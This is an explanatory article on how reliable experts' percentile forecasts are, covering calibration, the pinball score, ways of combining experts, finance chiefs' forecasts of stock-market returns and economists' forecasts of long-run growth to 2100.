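# How well do experts' percentile forecasts hold up? Long-run averages, technology costs and AI progress

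## Percentile forecasts of averages, and what it means to validate them

A percentile forecast gives the values that an uncertain quantity will fall below with given probabilities, most often 10%, 50% and 90%. Governments, firms and researchers ask experts for such forecasts when they need a number that nobody can measure yet, such as how fast an economy will grow over the next decade, what a solar panel will cost in 2030, or how well AI systems will do on a test next year. The middle value is the expert's best guess. The distance between the outer two shows how unsure the expert is, and planners often use it directly as the variance in a model or the margin in a budget. Psychologists, economists and energy researchers have studied for decades whether that distance is reliable enough for such uses, and people who forecast AI have more recently begun to.

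As an invented example, suppose an economist gives 0.5%, 1.8% and 3.1% as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a country's average annual growth over the next ten years. The economist thinks there is a 10% chance that the average will be below 0.5%, an even chance that it will be above or below 1.8%, and a 10% chance that it will be above 3.1%. That leaves an 80% chance that it will be between 0.5% and 3.1%. All three percentiles are for the long-run average, which is the mean of the ten yearly values, so a single year at −3% would not contradict the forecast. The outer percentiles are not a worst and a best case, since the economist gives a one in five chance that the average will fall outside them.

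Survey writers often avoid the word "percentile". *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analyses a survey in which company finance chiefs forecast next year's stock-market return by filling in the blank after "There is a 1-in-10 chance the actual return will be less than". They complete a matching line for the upper end.

### From a spread to a variance

The usual way to turn such an answer into a standard deviation is one line of arithmetic:

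standard deviation = (P90 − P10) / 2.65

For the economist above, the implied standard deviation is 2.6 / 2.65, or 0.98 percentage points, and the implied variance is its square, 0.96. With a normal distribution, the divisor would be 2.56, because the 10th and 90th percentiles each lie 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, and the standard deviation would be 1.02 percentage points.

The divisor 2.65 is an empirical compromise. *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables* (Keefer and Bodily, 1983) credits it to Davidson and Cooper, who had adjusted an earlier 2.70, and tests it on 78 beta distributions, a family of bounded curves that run from symmetric to very lopsided. The estimated variance was off by 5.6% on average. In the worst case it was 17.7% too low, which makes the standard deviation about 9% too low. A normal distribution needs a divisor of 2.56, and flatter distributions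 need a larger one (2.77 for a completely flat one), so a number somewhat above 2.56 works well across the family.

The rule does badly on strongly skewed quantities, such as many costs and dates. Keefer and Bodily tested a related formula, which uses the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, on lognormal distributions. The formula understated the variance by about 20% when the 90th percentile was a little under twice the median, and by 60% when it was 3.6 times the median. Working with the logarithm of the cost avoids most of this error.

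They also assumed that the expert reports every percentile perfectly, so the test measures how well the rule recovers what the expert meant, not whether the expert was right. The choice between 2.56 and 2.65 changes the answer by 3%, which is far less than the errors people make in setting the percentiles.

### Why an average varies less than a single year

Average growth over several years varies less than growth in a single year because good and bad years partly cancel. If yearly growth has variance σ² and the years are independent, the sum of h years has variance hσ². Dividing the sum by h divides its variance by h², so the average has variance σ²/h. With a yearly standard deviation of 2 points, a ten-year average has a variance of 4/10 and a standard deviation of 0.63 points.

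In real economies, bad years cluster, so good and bad years cancel out less. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.5 and halves with each further year of separation, the variance of a ten-year average is 2.6 times as large as under independence.

A long enough horizon still averages out the effect of clustering, but it doesn't remove uncertainty about the underlying mean. Suppose nobody knows the economy's true long-run growth rate, and a standard deviation of τ fairly describes that uncertainty. The variance of the average is then τ² + σ²/h. Only the second term shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so the standard deviation of the average can't fall below τ. If the underlying mean also drifts from year to year, uncertainty about the average eventually grows with the horizon.

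The table gives the standard deviation of average growth, in percentage points, when a single year varies around its mean by 2 points.

| Assumption about the years | 1 year | 10-year average | 100-year average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, mean known | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years, mean known | 2.00 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Independent, mean fixed but known only to within 0.75 | 2.14 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
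| Independent, mean starts known and drifts by 0.2 a year | 2.01 | 0.74 | 1.18 |

The economist's implied standard deviation was 0.98, which looks too cautious compared with the first row and about right compared with the second or third. Whether a forecast of a long-run average is too narrow or too wide therefore depends on the row chosen for comparison, and over a century the rows differ by a factor of six.

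A forecaster could easily confuse the spread of yearly stock returns with the smaller spread of their ten-year average. Boutros and colleagues put the standard deviation of realised yearly returns at 17.1 percentage points. If returns were independent from year to year, the standard deviation of a ten-year average would be 5.4 points. The finance chiefs were asked about a single year, but their answers implied a standard deviation of 5.5 points on average.

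### Coverage, calibration and the pinball score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and it should be about 80% for intervals between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Calibration is a broader property, meaning that stated probabilities match how often things happen. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) apply it to percentiles in *Calibration of Probabilities*. Over a large set of questions, a calibrated person's 25th percentile exceeds the true value a quarter of the time. Overprecision is a failure of calibration in which the intervals are too narrow for the person's accuracy, so coverage falls short.

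All of these are properties of a long run of forecasts, so one miss proves very little, and even ten outcomes give only a rough test. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten independent 80% intervals will catch six or fewer of the outcomes about 12% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time.

Forecasts can also have good coverage without being informative. A forecaster who gives absurdly wide intervals on eight questions and absurdly narrow ones on two will get 80% coverage while conveying nothing. The pinball score (also known as the quantile score) addresses this because it depends on how far each stated percentile is from the outcome, not only on whether the interval contains it. For a stated percentile q at probability level p and an outcome y, the penalty is p × (y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − p) × (q − y) if it is below. Lower scores are better.

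Suppose a more confident colleague has the same median as the economist but gives 1.5%, 1.8% and 2.1%, and growth then averages 1.0%. The economist's 10th percentile is 0.5 percentage points below the outcome, for a penalty of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The median is 0.8 too high, which adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the 90th percentile is 2.1 above the outcome, which adds 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21. The economist's total penalty is 0.66. The colleague's 10th percentile is on the wrong side of the outcome, 0.5 above it, and that alone adds a penalty of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

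| Forecast (10th, 50th, 90th) | Total penalty if growth averages 1.7% | Total penalty if growth averages 1.0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5%, 1.8%, 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 1.5%, 1.8%, 2.1% | 0.11 | 0.96 |

The narrow forecast scores better when it is right and is penalised heavily when it is wrong. The score is useful because forecasters minimise their expected penalty by being honest. If a forecaster slightly raises a true 90th percentile, the penalty rises by 0.1 per unit nine times in ten and falls by 0.9 per unit one time in ten, so the two effects cancel exactly. Starting from any other value, moving towards the true percentile lowers the expected penalty. The score's weakness is that it is in the units of the question, so a total of 0.66 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another forecast of the same quantity.

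### What laboratory studies found

Psychologists who ran tests of this kind found overprecision nearly everywhere. The research began with Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a draft that started circulating in 1969. They asked Harvard Business School students for percentiles of unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of eggs produced in a year. The range between a person's 1st and 99th percentiles should miss the true value 2% of the time, but in two of the groups it missed 39% of the time, according to a tabulation by Lichtenstein and colleagues. After the students saw their results and were urged to spread their extreme values, their ranges still missed 23% of the time on ten new quantities. The middle of the distribution was also too narrow. Before the training, the range that should have held half of the true values held a third. Gelman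 (2025), in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, calculates that for a normal distribution such a range would need to be 1.56 times as wide to hold half. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that random variation in the width of people's intervals explains some of the low hit rates, but the main cause is that the intervals are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as calibration would require. People do better when asked for the low and high bounds in two separate questions than when asked for one range, plausibly because each question prompts them to look for evidence on that side. The one-in-ten wording above has this advantage.

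These were mostly students answering trivia, which is the standard and fair complaint about this literature. Lichtenstein and colleagues also report a more relevant study, in which J. W. Pratt had one expert predict attendance at 175 films or double features in two local theatres over more than a year, with results coming in along the way. The expert's middle-half ranges held 37% of the outcomes when they should have held 50%, and the only apparent learning happened in the first few days. Their review also suggests that the percentile format may itself cause some of the overconfidence. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked one group for percentiles and another for the probability that the quantity exceeded particular values (say, that Canada had more than 25 million people). The implied 98% ranges missed 34% of the time in the percentile group and 5% in the probability group. This evidence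 is weak, because the groups had only seven to nine people each and weather forecasters in another experiment did better with percentiles.

### Two ways to combine experts

Surveys usually combine the answers of several experts, and the method of combining them can affect the implied variance more than the answers themselves do.

Suppose two experts give normal forecasts of average growth, one with a mean of 1% and the other with a mean of 3%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. Percentile averaging takes the mean of each percentile separately. The two 10th percentiles are −0.28% and 1.72%, which average to 0.72%, and the two 90th percentiles are 2.28% and 4.28%, which average to 3.28%. The result is a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, so the experts' disagreement does not widen the combined forecast.

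Probability pooling averages the whole distributions instead, as if a coin toss decided which expert to believe. According to Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, the variance of a pool of two experts is the average of their variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between their means. In this example, the variance is 1 + (3 − 1)²/4 = 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and the 80% interval runs from about 0.15% to 3.85%. If the second expert had expected 9%, the pooled standard deviation would be 4.1, while percentile averaging would still give a standard deviation of 1.

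Which method is better depends on how good the individual experts are. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both methods give the same mean and that averaging percentiles always gives the lower variance. They argue that it can still be the better forecast. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* studies a related method that takes medians across experts, and finds it better calibrated than pooling when the experts are independent and each well calibrated. If every expert's interval is already wide enough, pooling makes the group's interval too wide because it adds the disagreement between experts.

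The condition that experts be well calibrated matters most, and Cooke has evidence that it usually fails. He reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave percentiles for 580 quantities from their own fields whose true values the study teams knew. For each study, he tested whether the true values fell between the combined percentiles in the proportions those percentiles imply. Percentile averages failed at the 5% level in 28 of the 49 studies, while equal-weight pools failed in 2. Only 26% of the experts would have passed individually. When experts' ranges are too narrow, pooling partly corrects the problem because their disagreement widens the combined range, whereas percentile averaging preserves the narrowness. Many surveys publish the median of respondents' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th. These two medians describe a typical respondent, and using them as the group's uncertainty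 needs a further argument.

### Five ways to check a percentile forecast

Researchers speak of "validating" expert forecasts when they mean rather different things.

The most direct check is to wait for the outcome, and only this check, given enough independent outcomes, can settle whether intervals have the right width. It works best in weather forecasting. In one set of 432 forecasts of the next day's high temperature that Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate, 21% of the outcomes fell outside ranges that should have missed 25%. But forecasts of ten-year averages can be checked against only one new outcome per decade, rather than one per day. Asking more experts does not help, because three hundred economists who forecast the same country's next decade are all forecasting a single outcome. Adding countries helps somewhat, but less than their number suggests, because recessions spread across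 borders. A short record of this kind can reveal gross overprecision, but it is not enough to distinguish a well-judged 80% interval from one that should have been labelled 65%.

A forecast can be checked against past variability without waiting for the outcome. If yearly returns have had a standard deviation of 17 points and a forecaster's range implies 5, the forecaster is either claiming to know a great deal about next year or making a mistake. People make this mistake even with the data in front of them. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Brown gave 31 people the history of each quantity they had to forecast, such as eight years of quarterly consumer prices. Their 98% ranges missed 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, copying the historical minimum and maximum would have produced no misses. The other three series had only ever risen or only ever fallen,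 so the next value lay outside the historical range, though close to a simple continuation of the trend. Those three series show the limit of the method, since past variability is a good measure of uncertainty when the future resembles the past. For a new technology there may be no history, and for a long-run average even a century of data contains only ten separate decades.

Survey teams can test an expert's calibration without waiting for forecasts to resolve by asking seed questions, whose answers the team knows and the expert does not. A dozen or two can show within an afternoon whether the true values fall below a person's 90th percentiles about 90% of the time, and because the questions differ from one another, the results are closer to independent. But calibration on seed questions may not carry over to the real question. In experiments covered by the same review, Pitz asked for ranges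 that should have contained a third of the true values. They contained 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. Calibration therefore varies by subject even within trivia, and a good score on last year's growth figures is only moderate evidence of good calibration on an average over the next ten years. A bad score is stronger evidence, since it is hard to see why someone who is overprecise about the recent past of their own field would be less so about its future.

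Experts' forecasts are sometimes also validated by checking whether they agree with a statistical model. This can expose an interval that no reasonable reading of the data supports, and modellers have to state their assumptions about clustering and drift, which experts almost never do. But the model's result is also a forecast, and it depends on those assumptions. In the table above, four simple models put the standard deviation of a hundred-year average between 0.20 and 1.18 points, so matching one of them supports an expert's forecast only if that model's assumptions are sound. Experts and modellers also look at the same historical series, so they can agree and both be wrong. When they disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show who is wrong, and sometimes the expert knows of a break in the pattern that the model can't represent.

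A final test is whether forecasts are consistent with the forecaster's own choices. If managers who report more uncertainty also invest more cautiously, their percentiles reflect beliefs they act on. Boutros and colleagues cite work of this type, including a comparison by Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer of firms' growth expectations with their investment. Such work can show that forecasters believe their answers, but not that the answers are accurate. Pitz found evidence of this difference in a small experiment. Six people gave ranges, and a few days later they chose among bets built from their own percentiles. If the ranges had been narrower than what they really believed, they should have preferred to bet on the outer regions, but they strongly preferred the middle. Their bets showed at least as much confidence as their ranges, even though ranges of this sort were too narrow in his other experiments.

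## Finance chiefs' forecasts of stock-market returns

Duke University began its quarterly survey of company finance chiefs in 1996 and added a question on stock-market returns in June 2000. Few groups have given percentile forecasts of the same quantity for as long. Graham and Harvey (2018) report in *The Equity Risk Premium in 2018* that 5% to 8% of invited executives usually respond, which gives about 350 answers a quarter. Most respondents are chief financial officers, and the rest are treasurers, controllers and others with similar jobs. Duke now runs the survey with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and 473 people answered it in the first quarter of 2026, according to the press release quoted in EconomicGreenfield's *The CFO Survey First Quarter 2026* (2026).

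Respondents forecast the return over the next year on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They fill in three blanks: a lower limit, the return they expect and an upper limit. The limits use the one-in-ten wording quoted earlier. The middle answer is strictly a mean rather than a 50th percentile, but this matters little because yearly stock returns are close to symmetric.

Finance chiefs are domain experts only in a loose sense. They follow the market because investors compare their companies with it, but predicting it isn't their job, and hardly anyone does it well. The question is useful because nobody can dispute the outcome and anyone can look up decades of past returns before answering.

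### How often the return fell inside the range

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), analysed 13,346 one-year forecasts from the 40 surveys between June 2001 and March 2011. The actual return fell inside the 80% range for only 36% of the forecasts. It fell below the range for 30.5% and above it for 33.2%, when each should have been 10%. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual yearly returns were 42.2 points apart, and only 3.4% of respondents gave a range that wide.

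Later data gave a similar result. Boutros and colleagues extended the series to 2017 and focused on 14,800 forecasts by executives they could identify and follow over time. Coverage was 31.5% over the whole period and 24.0% in the surveys after mid-2011. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a Japanese study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki, in which company heads' one-year ranges contained the outcome 36% of the time.

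### A good centre and a bad spread

A low hit rate can come from ranges that are in the wrong place or too narrow. Boutros and colleagues found that the average forecast was 5.0%, the same as the average yearly return from 2000 to 2018. But the forecasts' average implied standard deviation was 5.5 points, compared with 17.1 for actual returns.

That difference alone is enough to produce the low coverage. With an implied standard deviation of 5.5, an 80% range extends about 7.3 points either side of its centre. If returns are normally distributed around the same centre with a standard deviation of 17.1, they fall within that range 33% of the time, which is close to the observed 31.5%.

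The narrow ranges would be justified if finance chiefs' forecasts explained 90% of the variance in yearly returns, which would cut the typical error from 17.1 points to 5.5 (1 − (5.5/17.1)² = 0.90). Ben-David and colleagues compared the average forecast in each of their 40 surveys with the return that followed and found no significant relation. Klement's *We really are bad at forecasting* summarises a 2023 study by He and others that reached a similar conclusion. Finance chiefs did only marginally better than the very poor rule that next year's return will equal last year's.

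The close match between the average forecast and the average return is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. With yearly returns this variable, an 18-year average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so an average forecast of 2% or 8% would also have been statistically compatible with the record. Errors in opposite directions also cancelled out. Returns in the survey's first decade were on average 3.1 points lower than forecast, so later forecasts must have been several points too low for the overall averages to agree. The data support the conclusion that finance chiefs had no large, lasting bias towards optimism or pessimism, but don't show that they could predict which years would be good or bad.

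### Thousands of forecasts, but few outcomes

In the survey of early 2008, none of the 280 executives whom Boutros and colleagues could identify gave a range that included the following year's return, which was −47.2%. All 280 were forecasting the same crash, which even a well-calibrated group might miss together, so their misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than 280 independent misses would be. The same problem affects the first study's whole dataset. Its 13,346 forecasts concern 40 outcomes, which overlap because the year after a March survey shares nine months with the year after a June survey. The data cover only about ten separate years.

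Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and calculated a standard error of 7.8 points for their coverage figure. It would have been about 0.4 points if every forecast had been an independent test, so the large number of respondents adds much less evidence than it seems to. As data arrived, the coverage figure changed from 33%, in an early draft by Ben-David and Graham with about 11,600 forecasts, to 36%. Even so, 36% is more than five standard errors below 80%, and doubling the standard error would not change the conclusion.

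The result doesn't depend on the crash either. If every survey counts equally, leaving out the one from early 2008 raises coverage by only about one percentage point. Coverage was still only 59% in the calmest stretch of the first study, from June 2003 to November 2006. No comparable crash followed the surveys after mid-2011, yet their coverage averaged 24%, well below the figure for the decade that included the crash.

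Many of the finance chiefs' ranges were also too narrow compared with the market's past volatility. Ben-David and colleagues measured volatility over every one-year period since 1950 and found a minimum of 5.1%, but 58% of the finance chiefs gave ranges that implied less than that. This comparison doesn't depend on how the forecast years turned out, so it could have exposed the problem as soon as the first survey was done.

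Boutros and colleagues also write that it may be unfair to call a miss miscalibration if markets become turbulent in a way nobody could have predicted. They therefore split changes in volatility into an expected and an unexpected part. They estimated the expected part with a simple statistical model that predicts the coming year's volatility from its recent level. The unexpected part is the difference between the volatility that followed and the model's prediction. Across surveys, the correlation between unexpected volatility and the share of executives whose range contained the outcome was −0.29.

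Market turbulence did reduce coverage, but the correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation between surveys. Turbulence also can't explain the low average coverage, because some years were calmer than expected, and in those years well-judged ranges should have contained the outcome more than 80% of the time.

Finance chiefs widened their ranges only slightly when expected volatility rose. Ben-David and colleagues compared their answers with the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next month. When the VIX was 9.4 points higher, the average range was 2.2 points wider, almost entirely because respondents lowered the bottom of it. If yearly volatility rose by that much, the range should have been about 25 points wider. The ranges contained the actual return 23% of the time in quarters when the VIX was above its median and 51% of the time in the others.

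### What executives learned from a miss

Many executives answered the survey repeatedly, and Boutros and colleagues used 4,643 pairs of forecasts made a year apart to see how they responded to their own results. Executives whose range had missed the actual return widened their next one by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from 12.3 to 14.3, while those whose range had contained it narrowed theirs by 5.6 points. Both changes are in the direction that would be expected from learning, but even the widened ranges were much narrower than the roughly 40 points needed to hold 80% of past returns.

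The effect also wore off, with executives widening their range by about 3 points after a first miss but not at all by the ninth. Executives whose early ranges were under 10 points wide most needed to adjust, but they added only 0.3 points after a miss, while those who had started above 20 points added 7.4. One respondent who answered 44 times began with a range of 5 points. The average width of that person's ranges rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and stayed there.

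Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which executives update their estimate of the market's variance by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. In a simplified form of their equation, an executive holds the estimate as firmly as if it came from n years of data. After a return that differs from the forecast by e points, the new variance is (n × old variance + e²) / (n + 1). Each year of experience increases n, so any single year's return matters less as the executive gains experience.

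A rough calculation shows how firm the beliefs would have to be. A range of 12.3 points implies a standard deviation of 4.6. If the return then misses the forecast by 20 points and n is 50, the formula widens the range by about 2 points. But fifty years of real data would have shown a standard deviation of around 17, so nobody could have arrived at 4.6 by studying the record. The model can explain why a firmly held belief changes slowly, but not how finance chiefs came to hold this one, which Boutros and colleagues say their data can't settle.

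Ben-David and colleagues tested whether poor numeracy explained the narrow market ranges. In the March 2011 survey, they asked how many years it would take for $1 to become $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of respondents came within a year of it without a calculator. Respondents with larger errors did not give narrower market ranges.

The problem also seems to extend beyond the stock market. In 2007, the same researchers used the one-in-ten wording to ask executives about the return on investments their own companies would make that year. The implied standard deviation averaged 5.3 points, whereas the volatility of public companies' return on invested capital was 36.5%. That benchmark is loose, because a project's return over its whole life should vary less than a company's accounting return in a single year. It is more telling that executives who gave narrow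 ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects, about which they had much better information.

Some evidence suggests that executives act on these beliefs. Companies invested slightly more when their finance chief gave narrower ranges for long-run market returns. A one-standard-deviation difference in narrowness was associated with extra investment of 0.6% of assets, compared with average investment of 8.7% of assets. Ben-David and colleagues don't claim that the narrow ranges caused the extra investment.

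### The ten-year question

Since early 2002, survey respondents have also filled in the same three blanks for the "average annual S&P 500 return" over the next ten years. Ben-David and colleagues had 13,058 of these percentile forecasts of a ten-year average. The table shows them alongside the one-year answers and historical figures for 1950 to 2011.

| | One-year return | Ten-year average return |
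| --- | --- | --- |
| Average 10th percentile | −2.7% | 2.2% |
| Average expected return | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Average 90th percentile | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Average width of range | 14.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Implied standard deviation | 5.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Historical width of range | 42.2 points | 12.4 points |
| Respondents with a range wider than the historical one | 3.4% | 18.0% |

The ten-year answers imply a variance of about 12.6, almost the same as the average in Graham and Harvey's longer series, which runs to the end of 2017. This is 57% of the variance that the historical range implies, compared with 12% for one-year returns. By this standard, the ten-year ranges are too narrow, but much less so than the one-year ranges. If they were centred correctly, they would contain the outcome between 60% and 70% of the time.

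The published ranges probably make the respondents look a little better at forecasting than they were. Graham and Harvey remove what they call lazy answers, in which both limits are exactly one point from the central forecast. These ranges are among the narrowest given. They also remove every negative forecast of the ten-year average.

If returns are independent from year to year, their ten-year average has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, as worked out earlier. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is then 2.65 × 5.4, or about 14 points. Finance chiefs gave a range of almost exactly that width for a single year's return.

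The finance chiefs gave a narrower range for the ten-year average return than for the one-year return, which suggests they did not answer the one-year question with a long-run average in mind. But they narrowed it too little, to 65% of the width of their one-year range, when it should have been 32% if yearly returns are independent. Because their one-year range was far too narrow to begin with, shrinking it too little left them fairly close to a sensible ten-year range. A respondent who ignored the horizon and gave a 14.5-point range for both questions would have done even better on the ten-year question. A reasonable range for a long-run average is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understands how averaging reduces variance.

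Ben-David and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that executives may be unsure of the market's underlying mean return, and that this uncertainty doesn't average out over a decade. In support, they found that ten-year ranges were wider relative to one-year ranges in surveys where respondents disagreed more about long-run returns. Uncertainty about the mean could explain the ratio between the two ranges, but not their size. If years are independent, both ranges fit a single consistent belief only when a respondent's uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of 3.3 points and they expect single years to vary around it with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The first figure is plausible, but the second is about a quarter of the market's actual year-to-year variation.

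Pooling the answers would give a wider distribution than the averaged percentiles in the table, because it would include the disagreement between respondents and give more weight to the minority with very wide ranges. Based on a rough estimate from the summary figures in the two papers, the standard deviation of the pool is about 8.5 points for the one-year return, still only half of what it should have been. For the ten-year average, it is between 5 and 6 points, in line with the 5.4 calculated above. The pooled ten-year forecast would therefore have had a reasonable variance, even though most individual respondents were overprecise.

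These comparisons test the ten-year forecasts against past variability, not against the returns that followed. The ten-year periods for the 59 surveys from March 2002 to September 2016 have now ended, so researchers could score those forecasts, but no one appears to have published such a scoring. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, objected to the 2018 edition of the survey results, saying the record was much too short to judge ten-year forecasts. That is still largely true, because the 59 periods overlap so heavily that they contain only two separate decades.

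Published figures allow a rough check of one of those periods. In the survey of May 2013, the average forecast for the next ten years was 6.4% a year, with average limits of 0.1% and 10.8%. According to Fortune (2023), the S&P 500 returned 10.1% a year after inflation from mid-2013 to mid-2023. Inflation was well above the 0.6% or so a year needed to put the return before inflation above the average upper limit. Part of the miss may come from the question's wording, which doesn't say whether dividends count. Dividends added roughly two percentage points a year, so a respondent who forecast only the index level came much closer.

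Other forecasters also underestimated stock returns for that decade. Morningstar's *US Stocks Beat Predictions Over the Past Decade* grades long-run projections that J.P. Morgan published in 2014, and finds that they closely matched the views of well-known investors at the time. The projections were single figures without ranges, so they can't be tested for coverage. But they suggest that the finance chiefs' low forecasts reflected a common view in 2013 and 2014, and that a larger or better-informed panel might well have forecast too low too.

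### Asking for the average or for the total

Duke asks for the average return per year. It could instead ask how much the index will gain over the decade, since either answer can be converted into the other. In *Measuring Long-Run Expectations that Correlate with Investment Decisions*, Haan, Sun and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,060 members of the US public to test whether people give equivalent answers to the two questions.

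Each participant first divided an imaginary $50,000 between stocks and a bond that was certain to keep its value after inflation, with a horizon of ten years. The researchers paid out a small fraction of the result, using the market's record in a randomly chosen decade between 1958 and 2022. After the participants chose, the researchers asked half the sample for the average yearly change in the S&P 500 over the next ten years, and the other half for the total change.

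The half of the sample who gave an average expected 5.3% a year, which compounds to 68% over ten years. The half who gave a total expected only about 16% over the decade. When the researchers converted each of those totals to a yearly rate, the mean was 1.4%.

Neglect of compound growth explains little of the gap between the two groups. Even without compounding, ten yearly gains of 5.3% add up to 53%. When the researchers divided the totals by ten instead of annualising them, the gap fell only from 3.9 to 3.7 percentage points. Thinking about the yearly average first did not help much either. The researchers later asked each group the other question, and people who had already forecast an average of 5.3% a year then forecast a total gain of about 21%.

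Forecasts of the average were closer to the market's historical growth, but forecasts of the total better predicted how people invested. Among people asked for an average, those whose forecast was one standard deviation higher put 4.3 percentage points more of their portfolio into stocks. Among those asked for a total, the difference was 7.5 points. Forecasts of the total were also about twice as strongly related to whether people had ever invested in shares.

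Answers could be accurate but irrelevant to behaviour, or the reverse. Accuracy here means that the group's mean answer is close to past growth, since the decade from 2024 is far from over. Relevance means that differences between people's answers match differences between their choices. If everyone gave the historical average, the group would be highly accurate by this standard, but the answers would not help predict who buys shares.

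Haan and colleagues think the total question works better because it reveals who is financially sophisticated. Their figures fit this explanation: in both groups, people with full marks on a financial literacy test gave higher forecasts than everyone else, and the gap was less than a fifth of a standard deviation on the average question but half of one on the total question. A plausible reason is that many people can repeat a typical yearly return they have heard, but few have a ready figure for a decade. Sophisticated people also hold more shares, so an answer that reflects sophistication will predict portfolios even if the forecast itself doesn't drive the choice. When the researchers accounted for income, attitude to risk, financial literacy and how closely people followed the market, most of the difference between the questions disappeared in the main comparison, but the total question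 kept a clear advantage in a larger comparison that used both answers from each person.

Finance chiefs are presumably more sophisticated than the public. Among people with full marks on the literacy test, the two questions predicted choices about equally well, but forecasts still depended heavily on the wording. These people forecast 5.8% a year when asked for the average and 1.8% when asked for the total. The experiment doesn't show how the wording affects the outer percentiles, because Haan and colleagues used people's stated probabilities of extreme returns only to check their results for the central forecast. The finance chiefs' average limits of 2.2% and 11.6% a year equal total gains of 24% and 200% over a decade, and it is unclear whether the chiefs would have given so wide a range if Duke had asked for the total.

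## Economists' percentiles for growth to 2100, compared with statistical forecasts

Climate economists need growth forecasts that run to 2100, because future emissions and the money available for coping with a hotter climate both depend partly on how rich people become. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, asked economists for percentiles of average growth over that whole period and compared the answers with a statistical forecast. They could not check either against the actual outcome, since even the shorter of their two forecast periods ends in 2050.

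### What the economists answered

The team asked each economist for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average yearly growth in real GDP per person, which is an economy's inflation-adjusted output divided by its population. They asked about 2010–2050 and 2010–2100, and about the world, the United States, China, and the high-, middle- and low-income countries. They planned to approach specialists in growth, trade and development, and modellers who use growth forecasts in climate work.

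The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), a set of interim slides, covers the 11 experts who had answered by then. The project fitted a normal distribution to each expert's answers about world growth to 2100, and the fits differ widely. One expert's had a mean of 2.34% and a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, which gives an 80% range of 2.1% to 2.6%. Another's had a mean of 0.60% and a standard deviation of 2.16 points, which leaves only about a 6% chance of growth in that range. The most optimistic expert expected 4.3% a year, with an 80% range that started at 2.8%, while a more pessimistic expert's range ended at 2.5%.

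The project combined the answers by averaging the 11 figures at each percentile and fitting a normal curve to the five averages. That curve had a mean of 2.29% and a standard deviation of 1.15 points. Christensen and colleagues published a median of 2.1% a year with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

A normal distribution with the published numbers has a 10th percentile of 0.7% and a 90th percentile of 3.5%. Average income in 2100 would be 1.9 times its 2010 level with growth of 0.7% a year, 6.5 times with the median of 2.1%, and 22 times with 3.5%. The distribution also implies about a 3% chance that average income will be lower in 2100 than in 2010. Expected income in 2100 is about 10 times the 2010 level, above the median of 6.5 times, because the fast-growth cases raise the mean more than the slow-growth cases lower it.

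Nearly all of the economists' uncertainty is about the underlying growth rate rather than year-to-year fluctuations. In the slides, the standard deviation of the world's yearly growth in the twentieth century is 2.7 points. If years were independent and the underlying rate were known, a 90-year average would have a standard deviation of 2.7/√90, or 0.28 points. For the group's standard deviation to be 1.1 points, the uncertainty about the underlying rate must be about 1.06 points. As a group, the economists did not treat 90 years of averaging as a reason for confidence. The expert with a standard deviation of 0.17 points did, but was more certain than would be justified even if the underlying rate were known, unless growth varies much less from year to year in the coming decades than it did in the last century.

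The combined figure also depends on how the team combined the experts' forecasts. Averaging percentiles leaves out the disagreement between experts. Pooling the 11 fitted distributions includes it and gives a standard deviation of 1.57 points, the square root of the sum of the experts' average variance (1.75) and the variance of their means (0.72). The 80% range for growth is then about 0.5% to 4.2%, compared with 0.8% to 3.8% from the averaged percentiles. The pooled range for income is 1.6 to about 40 times the 2010 level, compared with 2.1 to 28 times.

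Cooke's review of percentile averages, described earlier, suggests that the wider range is safer unless these economists were unusually well calibrated. The design in the slides includes no seed questions, so the team could not tell whether the expert with the very narrow range deserved as much weight as the others. The project also tried taking medians and trimming the extremes, which hardly changed the standard deviation (1.16 and 1.17). Both alternatives also ignore the disagreement between experts, so the similar results offer only limited reassurance.

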